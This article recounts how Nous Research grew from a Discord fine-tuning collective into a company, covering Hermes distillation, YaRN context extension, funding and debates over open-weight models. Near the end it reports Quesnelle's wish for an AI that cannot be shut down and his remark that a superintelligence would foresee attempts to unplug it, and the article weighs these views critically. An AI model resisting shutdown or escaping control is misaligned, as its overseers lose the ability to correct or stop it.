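# The Founding of Nous Research: Jeffrey Quesnelle and the Move from Discord Collective to Company

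## How a Discord collective formed around the first Hermes model

Nous Research is an artificial intelligence company that builds open language models, most of them in a series named Hermes, and software agents that use such models to carry out tasks. It grew out of a group of volunteers who met on Discord and Twitter. Its cofounders are Jeffrey Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Shivani Mitra and a developer known as Teknium.

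The volunteers' shared hobby was fine-tuning. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, using parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. A base model only continues the text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and can teach it to answer the question or to write like a particular novelist. It costs a small fraction of what the base model cost. Hobbyists can fine-tune a model on their own machines only if the developer publishes its parameters, also called weights, for download. Such a model is called open-weight, though the developer may still keep the training data and code private.

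Hobbyists were tuning language models years before Nous Research existed. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, and Malhotra was among those who experimented with it. In *Data synthesis for SOTA LLMs*, a Practical AI podcast episode from 6 February 2024, he recalled stumbling on a Colab notebook, a web page that runs code on Google's computers, and using it to tune GPT-2 on Edgar Allan Poe and H. P. Lovecraft. OpenAI then kept the weights of GPT-3 to itself, so hobbyists could no longer modify the best model as they liked. EleutherAI, a research group that had itself started as a Discord server in July 2020 to make an open GPT-3, supplied a substitute called GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Around the same time, the KoboldAI community formed to tune and run such models. Malhotra told Practical AI that many later Nous members learned their skills in communities like these.

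He considered the models available to them only adequate. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of much stronger base models, and hobbyists soon obtained the weights. A month later, a Stanford group published Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions, along with the method for making it. Malhotra gave Meta more of the credit, saying that Nous would not exist without it, but the Stanford method mattered as much to what he and Teknium did next.

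### Distillation

The Alpaca recipe is a form of distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. It starts with seed tasks, short examples of things a user might ask across many subjects. The stronger model receives these and generates more tasks of the same kind, then answers them. Software stores each result as a record with three fields: an instruction, an input for the instruction to work on (some tasks need none), and an output, which is the stronger model's answer. Malhotra's example on the podcast was an instruction to explain the solution of an equation. Filled in, a record on that pattern might look like this:

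| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Explain step by step why the given value solves the equation. |
| Input | 3x + 5 = 20, with x = 5 |
| Output | Three times 5 is 15. Adding 5 gives 20, which equals the right-hand side, so x = 5 is a solution. |

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of such records. For each record the training program shows the smaller model the instruction and input, which together can be called *x*, and measures how much probability the model gives to each token of the stored answer, *y*. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

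L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

a sum over the tokens of the answer that shrinks as the stored answer becomes more probable. Nothing in this procedure touches the parameters of the stronger model. Its text is enough, so a closed model that anyone can query for a fee will do as the source. The records are synthetic data, training examples written by another AI model.

Malhotra explained the appeal by comparing the stronger model to an engineer who has spent fifteen years learning a trade and can give a newcomer the compressed version. A large model trained on long, uneven documents about tax rules, for example, can generate a clean half-page for the smaller model to train on. He conceded that the smaller model learns the material imperfectly. It also learns things nobody intended to teach, so a model tuned on OpenAI's outputs might identify OpenAI as its maker.

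All this suited people who owned one graphics card each. According to Malhotra, the early members worked on laptops or, at best, on an Nvidia 3090 or 4090, gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the members could not have run it on their cards even if its weights had been released. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes and runs offline on one card. Small models were not very good, but distillation was a cheap way to improve them, since the main expense of the data was the fee for querying the stronger model.

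It did not make the training itself free. Standard full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program has to store the gradient and several running averages along with the parameter itself. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore needs about 208 gigabytes, far more than any gaming card holds. Some methods train only a small set of added parameters and need much less memory, and Malhotra recommended software for them on the podcast. For the models that made the group known, its members borrowed bigger machines.

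### From GPT4-x-Vicuna to Hermes

The Stanford group had used outputs from GPT-3.5. By Malhotra's account, he wondered what would happen if he used the same format with answers only from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. This would cost more but probably produce a better model. He then noticed that Teknium, a Twitter user, was already building such a dataset. At the time, Malhotra had access to some GPUs as a volunteer with Open Assistant, a project of the non-profit LAION. He wrote to Teknium and proposed that they pool their data and train a model.

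The undated model *gpt4-x-alpaca*, by maicomputer, was made by fine-tuning the Alpaca model on GPT-4's responses. Malhotra freely said that many people had come up with the same idea independently.

Malhotra and Teknium made their first model, GPT4-x-Vicuna, by fine-tuning Vicuna on their GPT-4 data. Vicuna was another early model fine-tuned from LLaMA. LMSYS, the research group that developed it, explained in *Vicuna* that it had tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to a sharing site. The European Open Source AI Index's *Vicuna* entry dates the model to March 2023. The commit history of Nous Research's *GPT4-x-Vicuna-13b-fp16* (2023) on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish models and datasets, shows that Teknium opened the repository on 6 May 2023, Malhotra uploaded the model from his account, karan4d, on 7 May, and Teknium added a description on 13 May.

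Teknium wrote that description, the model card, within days of the event. It lists about 180,000 instructions from five sources: Teknium's own GPTeacher set and an unreleased role-playing set, two sets that other people had published, and a "Nous Research Instruct Dataset" by karan4d and a third contributor, huemin. Training ran for five passes over the data on eight A100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Teknium also wrote that the data had been cleaned of OpenAI's "censorship", meaning refusals and stock phrases in which ChatGPT refers to itself as an AI language model. A model that never trains on refusals is less likely to produce them. But according to the card, the underlying Vicuna still tended to produce them, as expected of a model tuned on ChatGPT conversations.

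Malhotra remembered GPT4-x-Vicuna as just okay. He and Teknium guessed that they would get a better model by skipping Vicuna and training the base LLaMA model directly, and the result was the first Hermes. Malhotra gave only quality as the reason, though the refusals left over in Vicuna would have been another. Teknium uploaded Hermes on 3 June 2023, according to the commit history of Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-13b* (2023). That was four weeks after he opened the repository for its predecessor.

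Malhotra's memory of the dataset's size does not match what his colleague wrote at the time. He told the podcast that the first Hermes had used at least 50,000 examples and perhaps 100,000, but that he could not recall the exact number. The model card, which also survives with a compressed copy of the model, Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-13B GPTQ*, gives over 300,000 instructions. The card is the better evidence, because even GPT4-x-Vicuna had used 180,000, and a later card, for Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-Llama2-13b*, repeats the figure of 300,000 for what it describes as the exact same dataset. Malhotra may have been thinking of one contributor's share. GPTeacher's general instruction set, on Teknium's Hugging Face page, has 89,300 rows, which falls within his range. But this is a guess, and he was speaking of the whole dataset.

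The accounts also differ on who supplied the GPUs. Malhotra traced them to Open Assistant and LAION. Teknium's model card for GPT4-x-Vicuna credits a sponsor, Redmond AI, with the compute and does not mention Open Assistant. The card for the first Hermes also credits Redmond AI. Both accounts could be true if the earliest experiments ran on one set of machines and the published models on another, or if Malhotra met the sponsor through Open Assistant.

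The first Hermes drew far more attention than either man had expected. In the model card, its developers described it as a rival to GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, "across a variety of tasks". Some users suspected that it scored so well because it had been trained on the benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Malhotra replied that he and Teknium had not known what benchmarks were. This is believable of two enthusiasts with no academic background, but the dataset could still have contained test questions by accident, since it had 300,000 items, some of them collected by other people. Outsiders could not fully check, because Malhotra acknowledged that part of the original data was never released. Teknium later published OpenHermes, a separate dataset of 243,000 rows that people could inspect.

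### Inside the Discord server

"Nous", from the Greek for intellect, had been a label for side projects. Malhotra told Practical AI that it was "just a name we were using for our collaboration". When strangers began asking to join Nous Research, there was nothing to join, because he said it was only two guys. The cards suggest a slightly larger group, with huemin working on the dataset and "several other contributors" to Hermes, but certainly not an organisation.

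They set up a private server on Discord, a chat service where each group divides its own server into channels by subject. It began with about ten people and grew to about forty. Malhotra remembered a gifted sixteen- or seventeen-year-old who had not yet been to college, engineers in their thirties who had well-paid jobs at large technology companies and wanted somewhere to let loose, and older programmers who had already sold a business. Members mostly knew each other by profile picture and handle. Nobody asked for real names, and Teknium still goes by the handle.

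The organisers split the work into four areas:

- data synthesis, which looked for new ways to generate and format training records
- training, for people who were good at choosing settings such as the learning rate, or who wanted to try new architectures
- agents, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work on its own
- simulation, which Malhotra described as a bet on the future and which produced little at first

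Each area depended on the one before it. Better data improved training runs, an agent needed a well-trained model, and a simulation would need agents.

Access to the server's channels depended on rank. A newcomer saw perhaps two channels. Someone who seemed promising received a developer role, which opened many more. Members who had done good work in an area, or arrived with a reputation in it, received a role that opened the channels for its current projects. Members did not choose their own roles. The longest-standing members could see nearly everything, and they carried news between groups. Malhotra justified the tiers by saying that much of the work was unreleased and needed protecting until it was ready. The collective gave away its finished models, but a few people decided who could take part in making them.

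The collective had little central direction. Malhotra wanted to recruit people whose own interests would serve the group, then let them work independently with occasional check-ins. Individual members therefore led their own projects. Teknium ran Hermes, which Malhotra said he had not worked on since the first version. A volunteer known as LDJ led the Capybara models and worked with another member on a new method of generating data for them. LDJ also made Puffin to test whether a small number of hand-picked records could replace a large dataset. Quesnelle and his collaborators contributed YaRN, a method for extending the amount of text a model can process at once, without Malhotra's involvement.

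He came close to calling Hermes a solo project of Teknium's, but the model cards again give others slightly more credit. The card for the version built on Llama 2, Meta's next release, names Teknium and Emozilla, Quesnelle's handle, as leaders of the fine-tuning and dataset work. That model came out on 21 July 2023, seven weeks after the first Hermes, so the group was already sharing work more than the list of owners implies.

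### 2022 or 2023

Published accounts differ on when Nous Research began. Schwartz (2025), in the Fortune article *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, reported Malhotra's description of Nous as an open-source research organisation created in 2022 by volunteers who had met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) gives 2023, drawing on a note by the company's current chief executive, Dillon Rolnick, and so does The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M*. Wikipedia's *Nous Research* gives an informal founding in 2022 and a formal one in 2023, but its source for the earlier year is the Fortune article, so it is not independent evidence for that date.

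A 2022 start doesn't fit the work the volunteers were supposedly doing. Schwartz wrote in Fortune that they began by tinkering with models such as Llama and Mistral, but Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, and Mistral, founded that April, had no model available until the autumn. The models in Malhotra's own account, Alpaca, GPT-4 and Vicuna, all date from March 2023, and he says he noticed Teknium on Twitter only after Alpaca had appeared. Schwartz also wrote in the same article, in April 2025, that Nous had been mostly under the radar for two years, which is inconsistent with a 2022 start.

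The written record of Nous Research also starts in the spring of 2023. The name was in use by 13 May, when Teknium mentioned the "Nous Research Instruct Dataset" in the card for GPT4-x-Vicuna. The private server came later, if Malhotra is right that he and Teknium opened it in response to the fuss over Hermes. Nous Research's own list of releases has no entries from 2022, but it is weak evidence on its own because it starts with the Llama 2 version of Hermes on 21 July 2023 and omits the first Hermes.

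Before 2023, Malhotra and others had spent years tuning GPT-2 and GPT-J and helping in communities like KoboldAI, and some of the people who later joined may well have been talking on Discord in 2022. If that is what Malhotra meant when he spoke to Fortune, the date he gave is fair for the start of the friendships. But no dated record shows the name, the collaboration with Teknium, or any of their models before the spring of 2023.

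## Jeffrey Quesnelle joins and the collective becomes a company

Jeffrey Quesnelle had probably been in the collective for only a few weeks when he and Teknium led the work on the Llama 2 version of Hermes in July 2023. He had been programming for close to twenty years, but had done little work in AI. On his personal site, he lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics from Oakland University and a master's in computer science from the University of Michigan-Dearborn. His master's thesis analysed anonymity in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide who paid whom, and in a 2017 paper he studied how far an observer can still link its transactions. He also wrote a tool that fetches price quotes from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on a blockchain. Outside cryptocurrency, he co-wrote a 2015 reference book on Ethernet networks in cars and developed an emulator that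 ran Nintendo DS games on Android phones. In *it's a bunch of words I wrote*, on his blog, he described how he had got a Nintendo 64 emulator running in a web browser and said he would be helping at the car-hacking village of DEF CON, a security conference.

Quesnelle described his start in AI in *literAI*, a blog post written after the release of ChatGPT. He had done some graphics programming in an earlier job, and around 2018 he noticed that Nvidia's developer conference was becoming mostly about neural networks. He took an online course, found it a bit gimmicky, and returned to the subject only when Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT appeared. He was frustrated that "the coolest stuff was all behind an API", a paid connection to a company's servers. He wanted to run a model in a loop on his own machine without worrying about the bill. His project, literAI, used only open models to turn a novel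 into an illustrated podcast. While researching it, he contributed some data to Open Assistant, the project where Malhotra had found his first GPUs, though neither man has described meeting the other there.

### Halving the positions

In a March 2025 podcast interview, *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*, Quesnelle described how he joined. He was building a program that wrote choose-your-own-adventure stories. He loved such books but considered himself a good coder and a terrible writer, and he hoped AI would make up for his weak writing. He was limited by context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The best model he could run at the start took 512 tokens. LLaMA took 2,048, but a branching story soon outgrows that too, and ChatGPT already handled about 4,000.

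The limit comes from the way a model keeps track of word order. Its central operation, attention, compares every token with the others, but the comparison by itself carries no information about which token came first. LLaMA supplies the order through rotary position embeddings (RoPE). The program groups the numbers that represent a token into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow, and turns the arrow by an angle that depends on the token's position. For the token at position m, arrow number d turns by

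m × θ_d, where θ_d = 10000^(−2d/|D|)

and |D| is how many numbers there are in all. The first arrows turn quickly, about once every six tokens, and the last ones so slowly that they never complete a turn in 2,048 tokens. When the model compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and so on the distance between them.

LLaMA's developers had trained it on stretches of at most 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the slow arrows reach angles that never came up in training, and the output becomes incoherent. Quesnelle divided every position by two and left the model's parameters unchanged. The tokens at positions 1, 2 and 3 moved to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the last token of a 4,096-token text moved to 2,048, within the range used in training. In general, to stretch a context length L to a longer one L′, the program replaces each position m with m × L/L′. Half positions are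 valid inputs because the angle varies smoothly with m, but it was surprising that they worked so well.

Quesnelle posted the trick on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. Bowen Peng, who later became the company's chief scientist, wrote to him with charts from a more advanced version of the same idea, and they began to work together. Quesnelle then posted about it on Twitter. Teknium saw the post and invited him to a private Discord server of about 30 people. Quesnelle knew most of them by reputation and felt he had "broken into the inner circle".

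### Who found it first

As Quesnelle tells it, he discovered the trick himself by tinkering. The paper he later wrote with Peng assigns the credit differently. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, attribute the rescaling of positions to a team at Meta and, concurrently, to kaiokendev, a pseudonymous hobbyist. Under his handle, emozilla, Quesnelle receives credit for a refinement. A fixed division by two squeezes a short text as much as a long one, although the short text needs no squeezing. His version recalculates the scale factor s as the text grows:

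s = max(1, l′/L),

where l′ is the current length. Up to 2,048 tokens nothing changes, and at 3,072 tokens the factor is 1.5.

Quesnelle was open about this in 2023. His Reddit post, as quoted in the guide *LLM Context Length Extension*, began from the moment kaiokendev "first posted about linearly interpolating RoPE", though the guide itself names Quesnelle as the technique's originator. He also tried to bring in kaiokendev, with whom he opened a Hugging Face discussion titled "Work on a paper". The two of them and Enrico Shippole released a long-context model called LLongMA. Quesnelle may well have tried halving the positions on his own before he saw anyone else do it, but the 2025 interview seems to conflate that experiment with the later refinement he posted.

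Peng's account fits this order. His Reddit post, *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, begins with kaiokendev's SuperHOT model and the June 2023 Meta paper, which he had seen "just recently". Reddit numbers its posts in sequence, and Peng's number is lower than Quesnelle's, so Peng had already published his more advanced version when Quesnelle posted the refinement. The Hermes model card named Quesnelle as a project leader on 21 July, so he must have joined the server and taken on a large share of its main project within about a month.

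### What YaRN added

Dividing all positions equally puts neighbouring tokens half a step apart when the context doubles, or an eighth of a step when it is eight times longer, and the model starts to confuse the order of nearby words. According to Peng and colleagues, earlier attempts broke down beyond a factor of about eight, even with fine-tuning. Peng's first remedy changed the number 10,000 in the formula so that the fast arrows were stretched less than the slow ones. EleutherAI, whose researcher Honglu Fan co-wrote the paper, explained on its blog that this worked better than plain rescaling on an unmodified model but worse after fine-tuning, because it pushed some arrows slightly past the angles they had reached in training.

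YaRN, short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method", treats the arrows separately according to how many full turns each makes within the original context length. An arrow that makes many turns has already passed through every angle in training, and the model relies on it to order nearby words, so YaRN leaves it alone. An arrow that never completes a turn would reach unfamiliar angles in a longer text, so YaRN slows it by the full factor s. The rest receive a blend. If r is the number of turns, the new speed is

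(1 − γ) × θ/s + γ × θ,

where γ rises in a straight line from 0 at r = 1 to 1 at r = 32. Those two thresholds suited the Llama models, and the authors found them by experiment. For a LLaMA model stretched from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, so that s = 2, three of the arrows would fare like this:

| Tokens per full turn | Turns in 2,048 tokens | New speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 326 | unchanged |
| 128 | 16 | 74% of the old speed |
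| about 54,000 | 0.04 | 50% of the old speed |

The second addition changes how the model computes attention. The model turns its comparison scores into weights that add up to one, and YaRN first multiplies the scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is about 1.63 for a context 16 times longer. This concentrates more of the weight on the best-matching tokens. Quesnelle and his coauthors found the formula by trying different values on LLaMA models of four sizes and fitting a curve, and they offer no theory of why it works. It adds no computation when the model runs, because the multiplication can be built into the rotations the program has already computed.

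Peng and colleagues reported that YaRN needed ten times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than previous methods, which made it a good method for people on borrowed hardware. They extended LLaMA 7B's context window from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens in 128 hours of A100 time, or 16 hours on a machine with eight of these GPUs. Meta's team had used 640 hours to reach 16,000. They also extended Llama 2's window to 128,000 tokens by training it on segments half that long, and the model still predicted text well at the full length.

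Extending the context lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The original LLaMA 7B scored 35.7%. With a context 16 times longer, it scored 32.7% using frequency-based scaling without the attention adjustment, 30.0% using YaRN, and 25.9% using plain rescaling, which is close to guessing. Llama 2 7B lost only 1.3 points with the same extension.

Other developers quickly took up the group's ideas. Alibaba's Qwen 7B used Quesnelle's dynamic scaling, and Meta's Code Llama changed the base number much as Peng had, though Meta gave the method a different name. In later research, Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* treats the embeddings as a training aid that developers can remove afterward, and *Jet-Long* adapts the scale factor to the length of the input, as Quesnelle's Reddit post had proposed.

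### From server to C corporation

Quesnelle and Malhotra disagree about how the server began. Malhotra told Practical AI that the name came before the server. Quesnelle remembered joining a circle of established open-source developers whose server "eventually became the Nous Research Discord". The model cards support Malhotra's order of events, since Teknium was using the name in May 2023, before Quesnelle had posted anything about context length. The headcounts are compatible, since Quesnelle's figure of thirty falls within the growth Malhotra recalled. A newcomer that summer could easily have thought the server was older and more independent than it was, and it may not yet have carried the Nous name.

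According to Malhotra, Quesnelle and Peng had already been working on context length, but joining Nous gave them access to sponsored computing power and a central place to collaborate.

By February 2024 Malhotra was describing Nous as "very recently a company", specifically a C corporation, the ordinary form of for-profit company in the United States. A C corporation pays tax separately from its owners and can sell shares to outside investors, which is why venture capital firms usually insist on it. Preqin's investment database entry, *Nous Research, Inc*, and Wikipedia both name the same four cofounders and give 2023 as the founding year. Shivani Mitra's role is the least documented. By mid-2025 Wikipedia listed Malhotra as head of behaviour and Teknium as head of post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning, but gave no position for Mitra.

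It is unclear from these accounts who proposed the company, who approached the investors or how the founders divided the shares. Malhotra described forming the company as something "we" had done. In the 2025 interview, Quesnelle moved from the server to the mission its members agreed on without discussing how the company was formed. He later became chief executive, but that does not show that he led the incorporation.

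The date of that promotion is uncertain too. Wikipedia listed Quesnelle as CEO by June 2025, and TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, an undated summary of a podcast appearance, gives him the same title. His own site calls him "co-founder and CTO" (chief technology officer), and that description is probably not outdated, since the same page lists a 2026 publication. Preqin names Dillon Rolnick as chief executive in its entry covering October 2026, so Quesnelle may have returned to the technical post when Rolnick took over.

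### The first investors

Nous announced $5.2 million of seed funding, the first round a start-up usually raises, in January 2024. The newsletter Smol AI's *Nous Research lands $5m for Open Source AI* (2024) carried the news on 9 January, and the hosts of Practical AI congratulated Malhotra on the same amount about four weeks later. The fullest list of investors comes from CypherHunter, a site that collects cryptocurrency fundraising news, which dates the round to 10 January. It names two lead investors, Distributed Global and OSS Capital. The others include:

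- Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase
- Alex Atallah, a cofounder of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles
- Vipul Ved Prakash of Together AI
- Chris Prucha of Notion
- Sahil Chaudhary of Glaive AI
- Gavin Uberti of the chip company Etched
- Yonatan Ben Shimon and Thibaud Zamora

The amount is well supported, but the list rests on an aggregator and deserves a little more caution.

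According to Smol AI, the money was for a product called Nous-Forge. The newsletter's summary also describes a plan to build the transformer, the standard design of language models, directly into chips. That sounds like Etched's business, and the summary probably confused Nous with its investor.

Several of these backers came from cryptocurrency, although Nous had no blockchain product at the time. Malhotra later told Schwartz that the founding team was "crypto native" but had hesitated to use a blockchain until its research on distributed training gave it a reason to. Quesnelle's work on Zcash and Uniswap supports the "crypto native" description.

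The money let Nous pay people while keeping its volunteers, and Malhotra spoke of a "corporate branch" alongside the open-source collective. By April 2025 the company had a team of a little over 20, according to Schwartz. A later job advertisement, Nous Research's *Machine Learning Engineer, Evals*, lists 11 open positions and offers "good wages".

On the podcast, Malhotra conceded that changing from a purely volunteer group to a company brought new pressures. He promised that Nous would keep releasing its models and research openly, "indefinitely", and said it had no plan for a closed Hermes. Instead, the company would sell tools and services that made the free Hermes work better and were good enough that users might pay for them. This was one cofounder's statement of intent, made about a month after the funding news, and nothing he described would have bound the company or its investors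 to it.

### Models the company could not sell

Nous also had a practical reason to keep Hermes free. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, and by its developers' own account Hermes was such a model. The first version was also built on the original LLaMA, which Meta had licensed for non-commercial research only.

Malhotra advised against selling any model trained on GPT-4 outputs, though he stressed that this was his own opinion and that the company had no position. OpenAI had spent a fortune on its models, he said, and Nous wanted to respect its terms. He thought the group was safe because it gave its models away. If someone else built a product on one, that was good for them, but Nous made no profit and, in his view, bore no liability. This defence is shaky because the terms restrict developing a competing model, whether or not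 anyone pays for it.

Malhotra doubted that OpenAI would enforce the rule. He thought the large developers had probably trained on copyrighted material, and that a lawsuit might force them to disclose it. His example was Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had reportedly told users that OpenAI made it. He recalled that Google denied training on OpenAI's outputs, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the denial on Twitter but did not sue. But both companies had many reasons to avoid a court fight, so this one episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a start-up with $5.2 million. OpenAI could also act without suing, by closing the account that Nous used to generate its data.

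None of this mattered much for a hobby group, but it meant that a company would find it legally awkward to charge for its most popular product, and that its best training data came from a competitor. Malhotra's solution was to use a different model as the source of that data. He believed that the terms of Mistral, a French developer, allowed commercial use of models distilled from its own, so the group could apply the techniques it had practised on GPT-4 to a model like Mistral Medium. Until the group made that change, tools and services were safer to sell.

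### The other way out of Discord

EleutherAI, which also started on Discord, had faced a similar choice a little earlier. It at first turned down funding offers and relied on computing time from a Google research programme, but later accepted GPU access from the cloud company CoreWeave. It incorporated in early 2023 as a non-profit research institute. Because a non-profit has no shares to sell, it depends on grants and donations, but it has no investors expecting a return.

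By then, EleutherAI's leaders thought that enough other people were training and releasing language models, and they moved towards studying how models work and how to make them safe. But Quesnelle and his colleagues worried about what would happen if Meta stopped publishing base models, he recalled in the 2025 interview, and they decided that the open-source community had to be able to train its own. Most of the data was already on the internet, but GPUs were harder to get. A company could pay for them more easily because it could sell shares, although Quesnelle did not give this as the reason Nous became one.

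## The mission of open models and the arguments for and against it

Malhotra's promise to keep Hermes open was part of a broader mission, which the company has reworded several times. The early versions are hardly political. An undated seed-stage entry in Start Here, a directory of start-ups, introduces Nous as a leader in "human-centric simulators and models" and a challenger to the "conventional closed-model approach". Similar wording remains on Nous Research's support page, *Help*, which also covers Hermes Agent, the agent software Nous released in February 2026.

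By December 2025 the company's website had a more ambitious version, in which Nous Research described its mission as advancing "human rights and freedoms" by creating and spreading open language models and supporting their "unrestricted availability and use". By August 2026 its home page had a shorter one, in which the company promised to "create and proliferate open access to intelligence". These dates come from saved copies of the pages, so either text could be older, and the longer one was still online in September 2026. On its careers page in December 2026, Nous Research wanted powerful AI "in the hands of the many rather than the privileged few", a phrase it had already used in a 2024 essay.

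Open access to intelligence is a broader aim than open language models, and it suits a company whose best-known product is an agent that can run on other developers' models. Nous can pursue that aim by offering another developer's model, as it did when it made one from Tencent free for two weeks. The newer sentence also doesn't mention unrestricted use, though the company may just have wanted a shorter sentence.

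According to Dina's reporting, Nous now says it formed to push back against centralised, walled-off AI. Malhotra's recollections only partly support this. The withholding of GPT-3 had mattered to him, but he gave quality as the reason for making the first Hermes.

Quesnelle described the mission in more practical terms. In the March 2025 interview *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*, he called Nous "the open AI accelerator". Nous would try to remove anything that kept outsiders from using the technology, as short context lengths had.

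### Quesnelle's case for broad access

In the same interview Quesnelle explained why he thought outsiders should have the technology at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is elementary mathematics, mostly matrix multiplication. Anyone can reproduce it, so nobody can contain it.
2. Whoever first builds a model that can improve itself will pull far enough ahead to dictate terms to everyone else, much as the United States could after it built atomic weapons.
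3. If one group controls the technology, everyone else has to hope that the group is on their side. Its leader may turn out not to be a good person, or may be hit by a bus and replaced by someone worse.
4. It is therefore safer to give everyone equal access to the most capable AI.

He compared this with "what America did with firearms". He argued that individuals and small groups keep some autonomy when everyone has the same tools and knows that everyone else has them. He hesitated over whether everyone should also have atomic bombs, saying "I don't know", but he thought bombs were different because they need rare physical materials that governments can control.

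Training a frontier model also needs scarce physical materials. Governments can restrict GPUs even though they can't ban multiplication, and the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Quesnelle had explained earlier in the interview that large training runs need thousands of identical GPUs in one building, joined by cables that cost about $1,000 a foot. His interviewer noticed the problem and mentioned GPU clusters as a possible counterpart to the nuclear reactor. The claim that nobody can contain AI is much stronger for a finished model, which is a file that anyone can copy. It would also become truer if Nous succeeded with DisTrO, its method for training over ordinary internet connections. The company is therefore helping to make AI hard to contain, while its cofounder treats that difficulty as inherent to the technology.

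Open models are also a poor answer to the fear of a single winner. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, a gap that has lasted several years. If a self-improving model gives its owner a decisive lead, releasing a similar model to the public six months later will not make people much safer. Even with equal access to the weights, a company with 100,000 GPUs would have more power than a person with one, because it could run far more copies of the model. Quesnelle's response to this imbalance was Psyche, the network through which Nous hopes to pool GPUs from many owners.

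The firearms comparison is awkward too. The United States has a much higher rate of gun deaths than other rich countries. A gun also deters an attacker only if the victim can tell who is attacking, and somebody who uses an AI model to attack a computer network may never be identified. Owning the same model does not necessarily help the victim either, because a defender who misses a single weakness can still be attacked through it.

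Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall their copies, even if the decision to release it proves wrong. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. Quesnelle regarded the inability to recall open models as an advantage. He wanted a decentralised AI that "exists nowhere and therefore can't be shut down", so that no single government could take it away from everybody else.

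Astral Codex Ten is more reassuring, arguing that the six-month gap limits the threat of an open-weight model taking over, provided the closed models are under control. But its writer doubts that the big companies know how to align their models yet. The argument also depends on closed developers staying ahead, which Nous was set up to change.

Quesnelle was talking mostly about the near future. He was undecided about superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at everything. He is a devout Catholic and believes that everything will ultimately be all right, but he admitted that he would worry more if he took a purely materialist view, because a superintelligent system would foresee any attempt to unplug it. A network that nobody could shut down would then be a serious danger, and his only answers to this were his faith and the thought that the technology already exists.

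### Who pays for the damage

Quesnelle did want some restraint on the people who used these models. He proposed "the dog rule", under which anyone who gives an AI access to the outside world should be legally responsible for what it does, just as owners are responsible if their dog bites somebody. He argued that people who were liable would look for the safest system without a regulator having to design it for them. He thought trying to make harm impossible was worse, and compared it to raising children to believe they cannot hurt anyone, which leaves them helpless when one of them discovers that they can.

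Nous already applies something like the dog rule to its own customers. Nous Research's *Terms of Service* make account holders liable for everything that happens through their accounts and allow the company to cut off anyone who breaks the terms. But Nous knows who those customers are and often has their card details. It can't hold someone who downloads the weights to account in the same way. Quesnelle accepted that there would be rogue AIs and that somebody would have to "hunt down who did it". He likened this to people driving to another city and committing a crime, which he said happened a few times a year. The comparison holds only if such cases are rare and the damage is limited.

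Even when the police or a court can find the deployer, they may not be able to pay. Someone with $50,000 can lose at most $50,000 in a civil suit, whether the AI caused $1 million of damage or $1 billion. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the disasters that people worry about most. Compulsory insurance is one common remedy, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their liability policies.

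Other supporters of liability would put it on the developer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz proposes that if a model does something that would be a crime for a person with criminal intent, its developer should be strictly liable, perhaps even criminally. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a related case in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. He wants liability to give AI companies a reason to be careful, without officials having to predict every risk.

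A developer is usually easier to find than an anonymous user, and richer. But few small companies could afford to publish a powerful model if they had to pay for the harm other people did with it, so Mowshowitz's rule might end open releases without banning them. Quesnelle's version leaves that liability with the users, which benefits a company that gives its weights away.

Quesnelle suspected other people of holding similarly convenient views. Someone like the chief executive of Anthropic, he said, always calls AI dangerous and then concludes that he himself should decide who works on it. Quesnelle would have found the warnings more believable from people who were willing to outlaw AI and see their shares become worthless.

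Dario Amodei, the executive, has since proposed rules that would take some of these decisions out of his hands. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November 2026, calls for outside testing of frontier models, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under such a law officials could overrule Anthropic, so the charge that he wants sole control no longer fits his proposals.

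It would probably not satisfy Quesnelle, because Amodei opposes a general pause, and Anthropic would carry on building AI and keep its shares. A large company can also absorb the cost of regulation more easily than a small one, although Amodei aimed his proposals at frontier laboratories and Nous mostly fine-tunes other developers' models. Amodei's warning could still be correct even if he stands to profit from it.

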